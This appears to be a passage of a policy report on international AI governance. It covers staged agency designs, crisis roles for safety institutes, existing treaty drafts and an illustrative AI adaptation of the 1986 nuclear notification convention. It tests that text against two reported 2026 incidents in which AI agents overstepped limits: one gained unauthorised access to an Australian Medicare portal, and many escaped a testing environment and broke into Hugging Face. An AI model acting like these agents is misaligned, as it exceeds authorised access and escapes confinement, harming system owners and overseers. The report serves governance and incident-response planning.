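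Belfield proposes to build one in stages, which is more realistic than founding it complete:

1. National institutes test the newest models and share the results.
2. They agree on common methods and secure ways to exchange data.
3. Governments turn these methods into standards at the regular AI summits, with a permanent secretariat to keep the work going between meetings.
4. The agency begins to check whether companies keep their published commitments, at first from documents and later by remote technical means.
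5. Its auditors try out inspections of data centres.

Countries would have a strong reason to join because, under a companion treaty, only those that complied could import the most advanced chips. Companies would cooperate because their governments could refuse them chips too. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) identifies other inducements offered by the IAEA, which reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its Board for states with advanced nuclear technology and helps members with peaceful uses of nuclear technology. The AI agency could recruit staff from the institutes but would have to compete with the companies for them.

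Setting up a new international body takes years. The IAEA opened about three and a half years after Eisenhower's speech. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, but the organisation that inspects compliance could not start until the treaty entered into force in April 1997. Even a weak body can be slow to set up. Canada and France proposed the Global Partnership on AI in 2017 and launched it in June 2020. Backovsky and Bryson report that, at the insistence of the first Trump administration, its terms of reference kept it from developing "high-level AI norms or policy", and that its steering committee read this so broadly that the experts could not study governance at all. Bryson was one of those experts and was clearly frustrated, but the terms of reference do contain the restriction.

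Four to six years is therefore optimistic for an agency with real powers, and Belfield writes of "years or decades". If an accident happened in that time, governments would still be negotiating the agency's statute. It is also doubtful that the United States and China would both join. The United States controls much of the supply of advanced chips, so China would probably see a rule that made access to them depend on compliance much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. Hatz reports one scholar's conclusion that Moscow rejected that plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

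### A larger job for an existing body

An existing organisation has members, rules and offices, and it can do some work on AI without a new mandate. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks involving AI, and that the UN's digital technology office could write a protocol for AI incidents that cross borders. An organisation can adopt such a protocol without waiting for a treaty, and six months should be enough to write one. The protocol would bind nobody outside the organisation, but it could set out whom to call and in what order.

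A new intergovernmental organ takes longer to set up. Governments agreed in September 2024 to create the UN's scientific panel on AI, which may only advise, and it first met 22 months later, in July 2026 (Chesterman, 2026). In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of Matthijs Maas's book on global AI governance, Chesterman adds that when governments discussed AI at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024, they had no appetite for anything ambitious and very little money. The Financial Stability Board was set up much faster, but its founders were enlarging an existing forum during a crisis.

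The main advantage of using the UN or the ITU is that nearly every country already belongs to both. Finding staff would be harder, since the UN office would have to borrow engineers from national institutes. It also has no right to see a company's records. The ITU is slightly better placed because companies already take part in its technical groups, but they do so voluntarily and mostly to discuss telecommunications. Wilkinson and colleagues also warn that spending cuts are widening the UN's technical gap and that consensus tends to reduce its texts to what the least willing member will accept.

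Several bodies could share the work, as a supporter of the UN might argue. The international standards committee could start on a severity scale now, without ministers' agreement, while the UN office collects contacts. This seems sensible and would take few resources, but it would still leave nobody with the authority to order a draft on the day after an accident.

### Safety institutes with a crisis role

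Wilkinson and colleagues place more hope in the network of AI safety institutes, whose agreements with leading companies give them access that other public bodies lack. The Chatham House paper recommends that governments give the institutes formal duties in a crisis, fund the extra work, and place institute staff closer to political leaders. National laws would define in advance which events activate emergency powers. A government could then demand data quickly or temporarily restrict an AI system, subject to the courts.

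Internationally, the network would host rapid-response teams, modelled on the medical teams that WHO brings together during outbreaks and the computer emergency teams that many countries maintain. These teams would help identify the cause of an AI accident and stop it from getting worse, and their experience could later inform new rules. The paper proposes an expanded network as the best start, with a formal crisis organisation as a possibility for the future.

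The international network of AI safety institutes is probably the fastest way to assemble competent people. Governments agreed to form it in May 2024 and held its first meeting that November, so creating a response team within six to twelve months seems realistic. New legal powers would take longer, as the European Union took three years to pass its AI Act. These powers matter because the institutes now depend on invitations from companies. However, engineers who talk freely to a voluntary partner may consult lawyers first if the institute can shut down their product.

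Wilkinson and colleagues advise starting with countries that already share intelligence, such as members of the G7 or the Five Eyes group of English-speaking allies, and want allied experts to agree publicly on what caused a crisis. Both ideas make sense for the crisis response but could complicate treaty-making. If allied institutes had just blamed a Chinese model for an accident, China would be unlikely to accept them as neutral drafters. The institutes would be more useful supplying engineers to a negotiation that someone else hosted. They could prepare for that now by employing a few treaty lawyers and inviting Chinese laboratories to some of the less sensitive joint tests.

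### A core of two

A commission of American and Chinese officials would need the consent of only two governments, and there are good precedents for speed. In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a pair of centres for exchanging notices about missile launches, and the centres began work the following April. Wasil and colleagues describe the joint commission of the first START treaty, which reduced both countries' nuclear weapons. The commission included diplomats, military officers and technical experts. It met several times a year, either side could call a special session, and its discussions were confidential. A commission like this comes close to giving two countries a forum, a fast mandate and mixed staff in one place.

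An AI commission of this kind could grow out of the dialogue and incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026. Each side would get records from its own companies under its own laws and decide what to share, so no foreign inspector would have to enter a laboratory. Ding's research on American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, as summarised by Hatz, found that sharing more complex technologies required a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. The two governments would therefore do better to begin with contact lists and standard messages and leave joint work on the models for later.

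The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how a draft by two rivals can become a treaty that many countries join. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva, with the article on inspections left blank. Other governments then won changes, including a promise of negotiations on nuclear disarmament. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. But the two powers had needed years of talks to agree on a common draft. Many countries without nuclear weapons also still consider the treaty's terms unfair. Other governments would probably resent an AI treaty less if they saw the draft while they could still change it, especially since an accident with an American or Chinese model may harm their citizens.

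Either government could stop the work. Russia had halted inspections under New START, the successor treaty, by August 2022. It suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, which had nothing to do with the inspections. A dispute over Taiwan or chip exports could similarly end an AI commission, perhaps just when an accident made it necessary. A two-country commission would also leave the rest of the world without a secretariat. The core is therefore a promising start, but it would not be enough on its own.

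### What the sceptics get right

Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, argues that almost all attempts to build such institutions in advance waste effort. He thinks a cleverer design would not help, because the governments that matter have little reason to want these institutions. The United States can regulate its companies at home and needs almost nothing from other countries on AI. Any country that joined a Chinese initiative would risk its access to American chips and models. Smaller powers know less about AI than the governments they would like to restrain, and have little to offer them.

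Governments also disagree about how important AI will be, and they keep changing their minds. Leicht's best example is the EU's AI Act. It began as a technical law on a minor subject. Once AI became politically important, ministers took over from their advisers and reopened much of what had been settled, and the law nearly failed. A treaty negotiated over several years would probably go through this more than once. He therefore expects governments to respond to events with narrow deals that leaders reach under pressure. His precedents are the 1922 naval treaty, which came when Britain could no longer afford the arms race, and the 2015 Iran deal.

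His account fits the record well so far. Even the US–China channel is the sort of narrow arrangement between two governments that he thought possible. But the Iran deal is a weak example of doing without institutions built in advance. The leaders could improvise it because they could rely on inspections by the IAEA, which had existed for almost sixty years and already had staff who knew Iran's facilities. The AI Act can also be read as evidence against him, since standing European institutions were there to finish the law after the politics had changed.

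Chesterman likewise writes that major change in the institutions of world order requires crisis, and he points to the League of Nations and the United Nations, which followed the two world wars. He grants that swift action is sometimes possible and gives the Montreal Protocol as the example, although the ozone hole had already come as a shock by then. The IAEA's origins are less straightforward than he suggests. He traces the agency to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but Röhrlich considers it too simple to say that the bombings convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Even if a crisis is necessary, the agency's late start shows that a crisis can take years to have an effect, which is a reason to prepare the parts that do not depend on one.

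Chesterman's other argument, which may be more serious for treaty drafters, is that a handful of companies decide what to build, how fast, and when to release it. In a 2024 UN agreement, governments made commitments of their own but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights. He accepts that states keep considerable power, as American controls on chip exports have shown. A treaty could use that power only if each government had a domestic law requiring its companies to report. A government preparing for an AI treaty should probably pass such a law before spending much on a new international headquarters.

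### Whether smaller steps escape these objections

Three smaller steps would not require a new institution: a standing group of lawyers and engineers who keep draft provisions up to date, joint exercises, and a list of named contacts in each government. None of them gives outsiders access to a model's weights, so they avoid most of what the great powers object to. They fall short of the major change that Chesterman thinks would require a crisis. Leicht recommends something close to the first step. He wants short, modular proposals "in the drawer" that leaders can use at a crisis meeting in the middle of the night. He also wants officials in countries such as Switzerland, India and Qatar to understand AI better before they have to help negotiate about it.

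A drafting group can cope with fast technical change better than a treaty conference because it can rewrite a clause in an afternoon and nobody has to ratify the result. A dozen people would probably be enough, at a cost of a few million dollars a year, which a foundation could provide within months. Its members would need regular contact with the officials who might use their text. The Global Partnership on AI is again a warning. According to Backovsky and Bryson, it separated most experts from the governments that had nominated them and told them to choose their own subjects. They write that organisations that use experts well bring them together briefly to answer a question the organisation already has, and then take responsibility for the answer.

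Exercises help officials who may never have thought about an AI accident. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend them for practising public explanations and for finding out where the main parties disagree. They would be more useful for treaty-making if participants also had to agree on a one-page warning before leaving, because a definition that sounds clear in a report may fail when two governments try to apply it. Company engineers should take part, since they would supply most of the facts in a real accident. Keeping contacts up to date is the cheapest step and the easiest to neglect, because people change jobs and somebody has to ring the numbers regularly.

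These steps don't answer two of the sceptics' objections. A drafting group cannot make a company hand over its records after an accident, so it needs the backing of governments with reporting laws. It also cannot give itself the legitimacy to convene talks, and a text written by Western experts and paid for by a Western foundation might be worse than no text if Chinese officials saw it as a trap. Chinese lawyers and engineers would therefore have to take part from the first draft. A neutral government could reduce the remaining difficulty by offering in advance to host emergency talks, with a chair and a building already chosen. Wilkinson and colleagues name Switzerland and Singapore among the possible hosts, and neither Washington nor Beijing would have to accept the offer until it needed a venue.

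## Writing AI treaty texts in advance

A drafting group that started work today would have to decide how much of a treaty to write before anyone knew what kind of accident it was for. If it wrote too little, negotiators would still begin with a nearly blank page, and if it wrote too much, the text might fit a crisis that never came. Wilkinson and colleagues list three things that an off-the-shelf treaty needs:

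- A fixed core. States should settle the scope, the main obligations, the wording and the means of implementation while the text is still a "zero draft", the earliest version that circulates. They should also settle compliance in general terms.
- Adjustable parts. Provisions on a particular sector, group of actors or type of harm should be modules, so that negotiators can choose the ones that match the crisis. The treaty also needs a way to change over time, such as an amendment procedure.
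- Enforcement mechanisms that already exist and that the people who carry out the treaty are ready to use, alone or together with new ones.

Most of the difficulty is in the fixed core. If the United States and China could agree on the main obligations of an AI treaty before a crisis, they probably wouldn't need a crisis to conclude it. Wilkinson and colleagues answer that governments can agree on a text without agreeing to be bound by it, and can leave enforcement, the sharing of burdens and limits on sovereignty until later. American and Soviet experts did roughly this with the IAEA's 1985 guidelines. But objections over cost and sovereignty also defeated the binding rules on reactor safety proposed after Fukushima, so a text that postpones these issues may be much less complete than it looks.

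### The hydrofluorocarbon draft

The Chatham House example of an off-the-shelf text comes from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. In October 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, its parties adopted an amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), powerful greenhouse gases that had replaced ozone-destroying chemicals in refrigerators and air conditioners. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, a fully drafted, US-led amendment had been ready for years, so governments reached agreement faster once they were politically aligned.

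The UN records show a more complicated history. UNEP's *Draft decisions and proposed amendments to the Montreal Protocol* (2009), dated 27 August, contains an HFC amendment from the small island states of Micronesia and Mauritius. Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on environmental talks, confirms that the parties first considered such an amendment at their meeting that November. By 2010 they had two proposals, one from the United States, Canada and Mexico and one from the islands. A list by IGSD (2016), an environmental policy institute, shows that four more countries, including the Philippines, had joined the island proposal by then. India and the European Union later also submitted proposals, and the EPA, the US environmental regulator, describes the resulting amendment as the product of years of negotiation.

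Governments argued over rival drafts of the Kigali Amendment for seven years before agreeing, and no sudden shock prompted the agreement. Kigali is therefore weak evidence about how quickly governments can adopt a prepared text in a crisis.

This example is better evidence for putting drafts in front of a body that meets regularly. The parties to the Montreal Protocol met every year, and two small countries could put a text on their agenda. The protocol already had a committee for cases of non-compliance, so the amendment did not need to create one. Wilkinson and colleagues also credit informal discussions alongside the official ones, where countries could explore ideas without taking official positions. They suggest that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI could offer something similar. That would be useful, but AI has no worldwide treaty that a small country could propose to amend.

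### What states would have to do under the existing AI drafts

Several AI treaty drafts already exist, and most would require far more of states than a duty to warn. The most detailed is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects artificial superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it. The draft would ban superintelligence, defined as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test a system for that ability, so the practical rules limit computing power instead.

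Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations a computer performs. States would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. They would report smaller runs, down to 10²² FLOP, in advance. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, they would also have to move every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into facilities open to inspection. A new agency would supervise all this. Its director could change some limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless a council of fifteen states approved it.

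MIRI writes that its staff are not policymakers, that the numbers in the draft are guesses, and that in practice several separate treaties would probably cover the same ground. It also explains that the draft had to create a new agency because AI has no body comparable to the IAEA, which was already more than ten years old when the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it responsibility for inspections.

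*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty. Developers working above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and management. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. This is the closest existing proposal to an off-the-shelf treaty in the strict sense, because governments would consent in advance and a finding of unacceptable risk would then trigger the pause.

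The weakness is that the trigger depends on tests, and Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's own warning that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also describe a disagreement over the burden of proof. The researcher Luca Righetti wants tests so convincing that a bad result would persuade policymakers to act, such as a controlled trial of whether AI helps untrained people make a biological weapon. Others want developers to show that their systems are safe before continuing. Unless the treaty settles this, two institutes could reach opposite decisions about a pause from the same inconclusive results.

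The earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set their lowest compute thresholds anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The proposals use these thresholds for different purposes, but the range is still a reason not to write numbers into a treaty years ahead. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for a given ability, and two of the researchers they cite would revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. Thresholds therefore belong in an annex that is easy to change.

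Some drafts contain duties that could stand alone. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) combines the cap with duties to prepare and test emergency response plans, open new channels of communication and protect whistleblowers. A government that rejected the cap might still accept these duties. Others have proposed a framework convention on AI with later protocols. Two scholars who favour this approach advise listing the protocols at the outset, with dates for negotiating them, which would make it harder for governments to sign the framework and stop there.

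The drafts also suit crises of very different severity. Governments would probably consider MIRI's text only after something had convinced them that human survival was at stake. If an AI agent broke into a foreign health agency, they would need a much more limited agreement, and fewer people have drafted one.

### Whole texts or components

Some supporters of a strong AI treaty consider detailed drafting premature because governments reach treaties by trading concessions, and at the start neither side knows what the other would concede. Countries in trade talks, for example, begin with a shared wish to trade more and discover one another's limits over several rounds. Anyone who drafts the terms in advance can only guess at those limits. These supporters also think it is too early to claim that Washington or Beijing would never accept a given rule, because nobody has yet offered either of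 them much in return. They argue that negotiators first need a clear common goal, and that the Pandemic Agreement went badly because governments never shared one.

This is probably right about the main obligations, as the bargaining over the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed, but less convincing about the rest of a treaty. Few governments would demand a concession for keeping a contact point open at night, but someone still has to write that clause. A stock of separate clauses, like the one the drafters of 1986 found in the IAEA's guidelines, is therefore likely to be more useful than a complete treaty. Writing a complete treaty is still a good way to find out which clauses are missing.

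Truby's *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, which seems to have appeared first in *TIME*, argues that existing law already contains these components. He cites the WHO's power to declare a global health emergency, the duty to give rapid notice of a nuclear accident, agreements that let emergency satellite equipment cross borders, and the round-the-clock contact points of cybercrime treaties. He proposes that governments add a shared definition of an AI emergency, a basic severity scale and a global coordinator within the UN. He argues that the definition should include cases in which officials only suspect that AI is involved, since the first signs would often look like an ordinary outage. According to the NUS Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, his second essay, on AI that escapes control, adds shutdown measures and a single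 authorised channel for communication.

An article in Just Security, a legal journal, appears to contradict Truby, stating that diplomatic channels for a fast, coordinated response to AI harms "simply do not exist". The contact network of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime is open only to that treaty's parties, and only for police cooperation. Truby and the article can both be right, because his components are mostly models to copy, and few of them could be used to send a warning about AI today. The easiest way to judge how much work the copying would take is to try it.

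### An illustration: the 1986 convention adapted to AI

The following text is an illustration that no government has proposed. It adapts the 1986 notification convention, using the 15 August draft in the IAEA report. "The Agency" means whichever organisation governments choose as the host body.

| 1986 article | What it provides | Change for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Lists six kinds of nuclear facility and activity, and sets the notification trigger | Rewrite |
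| 2. Notification | Immediate notice to affected states and the Agency, then details | Keep both steps; define when the duty begins |
| 3. Other accidents | States may report accidents outside the list | Keep, mainly for military systems |
| 4. Relay | The Agency passes warnings on | Keep; restrict who receives details |
| 5. Information | Lists what a state must report | Rewrite most of the list |
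| 6. Consultations | The notifying state answers an affected state's questions | Extend to states that have had no notice |
| 7. Contact points | Each state names a contact point, available at all hours | Keep |
| 8. Monitoring | The Agency helps certain states without nuclear activities plan radiation monitoring | Replace with help in searching computer records |
| 9–10. Other agreements | States may conclude further arrangements; existing treaties stand | Keep |
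| 11. Disputes | Arbitration or the International Court of Justice, with an opt-out | Keep |
| 12. Entry into force | Thirty days after three states consent | Keep |
| 13. Provisional application | A state may apply the treaty before it is bound | Keep |
| 14. Amendments | Conference and a two-thirds majority of all parties | Keep for the articles; add annexes with tacit acceptance |
| 15–17. Withdrawal, depositary, languages | Standard clauses | Keep |

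More than half of the articles need little or no change, because they deal with governments and how they communicate, and contain almost no physics. Article 12 lets a regional organisation join in its own right for matters within its powers. This provision suits AI better than it suited reactors, and the European Union, whose Commission supervises general-purpose AI models, could use it. A system that started with three states would be of limited use without the United States, where many of the leading developers are based.

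Article 1 cannot simply be copied. The 1986 drafters could list facilities because only a limited number of activities involve dangerous amounts of radioactive material. A harmful AI agent can run in almost any data centre, and a compute threshold would miss weaker models that can still do serious damage. The illustration lists types of conduct instead:

> This Convention applies when an AI system run by a State Party, or by a person or company under its jurisdiction or control, acts outside what its operator intended or authorised and
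>
> (a) enters a computer system without permission,
>
> (b) disrupts an essential service, such as a hospital, a power grid or a payment network, or
>
> (c) leaves the computing environment its operator meant to confine it to,
>
> if the event has affected, or could affect, people or computer systems in another State. It applies as soon as there are reasonable grounds to suspect such an event.

The words "intended or authorised" exclude deliberate hacking by governments, which no state would report anyway, and crimes that people commit with AI, which police networks can handle. Excluding crimes is a real loss, because a criminal attack may do more damage than an accident, and Truby would include such attacks. But a narrow treaty on accidents seems far easier to agree on. A government could try to avoid the duty to report by claiming that it had authorised the agent's actions, but it would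 be admitting to an attack.

Article 2 needs a starting point for the duty. The 1986 text requires notice "forthwith" and assumes that a government will learn quickly of a serious reactor accident. That assumption is unsafe for AI, where a private company may be the only one that knows. The illustration therefore adds a duty to legislate, with time limits that are placeholders:

> A State Party shall notify the affected States, directly or through the Agency, within 24 hours of learning of the event. It shall require companies under its jurisdiction to report such events to its contact point within 72 hours of first suspecting them.

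The time, nature, cause and likely development of the event can stay in Article 5, and so can the protective measures. The weather and the chemical form of the release have to go. A warning about an AI agent would instead include:

- which system it reached, precisely enough for the owner to find it
- which model and version it was, and what access it had to tools and networks
- what it read, changed, copied or left behind
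- whether it is still running, and whether other copies could do the same
- which traces the owners of other systems should look for
- what the company has not yet checked.

The drafters should also reverse the 1986 rule on confidentiality, which let recipients use the information freely unless the sender had provided it in confidence. A description of an unrepaired security weakness would help attackers, so the details should at first go only to the affected state. The fact that an incident happened needs less protection, and the treaty should set a date after which governments may publish it.

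### First test: the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), the agent ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI was evaluating. The company found no evidence that the agent had read patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. The table uses Australian dates, so it places the access early on 19 June, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

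| Date in 2026 | What happened | Under the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access | No duty yet, because nobody has noticed |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | The company's 72 hours begin, at the latest |
| 16 August | | Last day for the United States to notify Australia |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | |
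| 11 September | Staff find the email | |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the problem, tells the national signals intelligence agency and takes the site offline | |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | |

The notice came 83 days after the event, or 84 if the American date of the access is paired with the Australian date of the email. The company knew for at least 29 of those days. The illustration would have brought the notice forward by 25 days, but it could not have shortened the first 54.

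The United States would have owed the notice, because an American company was running the agent. It would be less clear which country owed it if a customer in Singapore had sent the agent out through OpenAI's service. Singapore would then have jurisdiction over the customer, but most of the records would be in the United States. The company that "runs" an agent should therefore be defined as the one whose computers run the model, since that company can usually find out what happened. This definition leaves a gap for models with published weights, which a customer can run without keeping records.

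The incident also shows the problem with copying the 1986 trigger, which applies only if a release could be significant for another state. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports, and the agency's staff had rated it as low. An American official could have decided in good faith that no notice was due. Yet the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "obviously unacceptable" and expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A government may want to know about a break-in even if it did little damage, so a trigger based on conduct works better here than one based on harm.

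OpenAI said it delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The 1986 text already deals with this problem. A state needs to send only the information it has at the time, but it must add to it as the situation develops.

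The email's content was fairly good. It outlined what the agent had done and what the company's review had not found, and it offered supporting evidence and a briefing. But it went to an inbox for tips from the public, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard of it. A contact point monitored at all hours, as under Article 7, would probably have saved most of that time. The official route has risks too, because a ministry in Washington could hold a warning back for political reasons. A company should therefore also have to warn the owner of the affected system directly.

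Without a domestic reporting law, the American government might not have learned of the event, and its duty might never have begun. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was voluntary and said they would welcome a legal duty, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Australia plans to introduce such a law in 2027. It may help with companies that do business there, but the treaty would rely mainly on the law of the developer's own country. The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* notes that California, New York and the European Union have rules on reporting AI incidents, while the United States has no federal plan for responding to one. California's rules might not have covered an incident as mild as this one.

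A law that supported the treaty would need at least these provisions:

- It would cover models that a company is still testing, since the Medicare agent ran on one.
- It would require companies to keep records of what their agents do and to search them regularly. OpenAI found the Medicare incident in a retrospective review of billions of runs, and no reporting deadline can help before a company looks.
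- It would let the national contact point share reports with foreign governments, even when they contain trade secrets.
- It would say how regulators may use the reports.

The last provision involves a trade-off. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), an Australian parliamentary committee recommended in December that regulators be barred from penalizing companies based on information the companies have to report, although regulators could still investigate independently. Companies would probably report earlier and more openly under such a rule, but the owners of the affected systems may feel that it is too lenient, particularly if the company's own report is the only good evidence.

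### Second test: Hugging Face

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that many of its agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The attack took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, published in August. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

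This incident was far more serious than the one in Australia, yet the illustration might not cover it. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so no other state was obviously affected. People in many countries download models from Hugging Face, so the attack arguably "could affect" them, but on that reading almost any incident involving the internet would be international. Drafters of an AI treaty can't rely on distance to rule out most small incidents, as the 1986 drafters could with accidents.

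One solution is to require a state to notify the Agency whenever an AI system escapes its confinement and can reach the internet, even if every known victim is in that state. Italy wanted a similar rule for nuclear accidents in 1986 and did not get it. In the OpenAI case, a notice in late July might have led Australian agencies to check their systems for traces of the company's agents. It might also have achieved nothing, since Kwon agreed that the Medicare access might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email.

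A wider trigger would produce many more warnings. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which agents did things their users did not intend. Under Article 4 of the 1986 convention, the Agency must pass every required notice to all parties immediately. That is sensible for nuclear accidents, which are rare, but officials who received a hundred AI alerts in a few months would soon stop reading them carefully. The Agency should send an urgent alert to all parties only if an agent is still active or other countries' systems share the same weakness. Other notices could go to the affected states immediately and to everyone else in a regular summary.

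Article 6 also has a gap, because it lets an affected state put questions only to a state that has already sent information. In the Hugging Face incident, the victim knew about the attack before the developer knew that its agents were involved. The treaty could let a state that finds an unexplained intrusion send a description of it to every contact point. Each government would then have to ask its AI companies whether one of their systems was responsible, and reply within a few days. Intelligence agencies might use such requests to learn about foreign models, so the first reply should be limited to yes, no or not yet known.
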